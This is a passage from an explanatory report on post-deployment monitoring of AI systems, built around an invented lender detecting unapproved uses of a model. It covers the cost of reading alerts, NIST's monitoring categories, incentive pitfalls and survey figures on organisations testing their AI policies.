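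Stopping something like the card team's limit cuts two weeks sooner would be worth even $52,000, but that would be far too much to pay to catch a score borrowed for planning staff shifts. The lender should therefore set a low alarm level for systems whose output could easily be used in a consequential decision, and a high one for the rest.

The same reasoning applies to a single alert, which is worth reading if

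chance it is real × harm per week × weeks saved > cost of reading it

Reading an alert costs $25 here. If reading it would reveal repurposing four weeks sooner, and that use might be costing customers $30,000 a week, the alert is worth reading even if the chance that it is real is one in 4,000. If the possible loss is $50 a week, the chance has to be at least one in eight. The harm must include customers' losses as well as the lender's.

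These calculations hold only if someone reads the alerts. If an alarm level gives one reviewer 50 hours of work a week, some alerts will go unread, and the lender can't choose which harmful uses the unread alerts concern.

The lender also has to decide whether to count conversations or unapproved uses. Its hardship classifier flags 18 conversations for each one that contributes to a decision, so at two minutes per conversation, finding each one takes 36 minutes of reading. If most of the 270 conversations it finds in a month come from one manager, the lender needs about 163 hours of reading to discover a single unapproved use.

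### The scarcity of tested methods

There is little official guidance on any of this. The fullest survey of the problem comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. They found wide agreement that organizations should monitor AI after deployment, but concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are at an early stage. One participant described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". The invented lender has the same difficulty when it wants to know how good its checks are. The workshops and papers date from June 2025 or earlier, so some newer methods may be missing.

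Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its service is consistent
- human factors, or how people interact with it
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts on people

None of the six categories is devoted to a change of purpose, although the NIST report gives "new or changing contexts" as a reason to monitor. Compliance comes closest, because one of its sample quotations is about checking use against the acceptable-use policies of the organization and the model's developer. But the category is defined as measuring a system's components, and the invented lender's card team didn't change any. The report's open questions about methods include one from a workshop participant, who asked what a system's actual uses turn out to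 be and how they shift from expectations. An organization that built its monitoring plan from the six categories could easily leave out repurposing, so it should add a line for it.

Participants also found it hard to log activity when a system's parts run on separate infrastructure. If the lender keeps the card system's log separate from the scoring log, it will miss uses that only a combined log would reveal. Those uses would belong to the hidden group, making the estimate of 34 even less reliable.

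Poor incentives can make the results even worse. Participants described competitive pressure to move fast and a lack of reasons to report incidents, and asked how far anyone can trust a company to monitor its own compliance. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to get, which leads two checks to favor the same uses. They worried about Goodhart's law too, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. If the lender paid reviewers for the share of planted cases they found, the reviewers would soon learn what a dummy account looks like. The coordinator should change the design of the cases and keep the results out of pay reviews.

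Approval can also be slow. One participant complained that even exempt studies involving people can wait months for permission. The lender could avoid this by approving a year's planted tests at once, with limits on what the coordinator may do.

### How many organizations test their policies

Klokner (2026) says in *AI in the Audit Room* that many more organizations have an AI policy than test whether it works. The available survey figures mostly concern related kinds of test. ISACA, a professional association whose members include IT auditors and security staff, found in its poll *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) that 38% of organizations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, 30% had a limited one and 25% had none. ISACA reported separately that only 12% of respondents to the same poll said their organization had a documented process for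 shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. The poll also found that 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident.

The 12% figure measures whether an organization can stop a system after finding a harmful use, not whether it would find that use. The same is true of a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which one in five organizations had tested a response plan for AI failures (Insurance Business, *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*). AI Magazine (2026) reports that 79% of organizations said they audit or test AI models, but that figure doesn't cover how the models are used. The invented lender could have answered yes to that question while its card team was cutting limits.

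A survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, by the accounting firm EY, comes closer to detection. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they couldn't detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% knew their organization had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster. Among companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems. EY sells such reviews, and companies may choose to review the deployments that already worry them, so the figure for all deployments could be lower.

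Checks can also find errors too late. In a survey by the reporting-software company Workiva, 26% of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that had already reached board members or people outside the organization (Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026)). These late finds still count as successes in a tally of errors found, which is one more reason to record how long each error went undetected.

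All these figures are self-reported. Beyond the 26% who told EY that they couldn't detect unauthorized agents, some of the other 74% may have the same weakness without knowing it. They could find out by running one harmless agent without telling the people responsible for detecting it.
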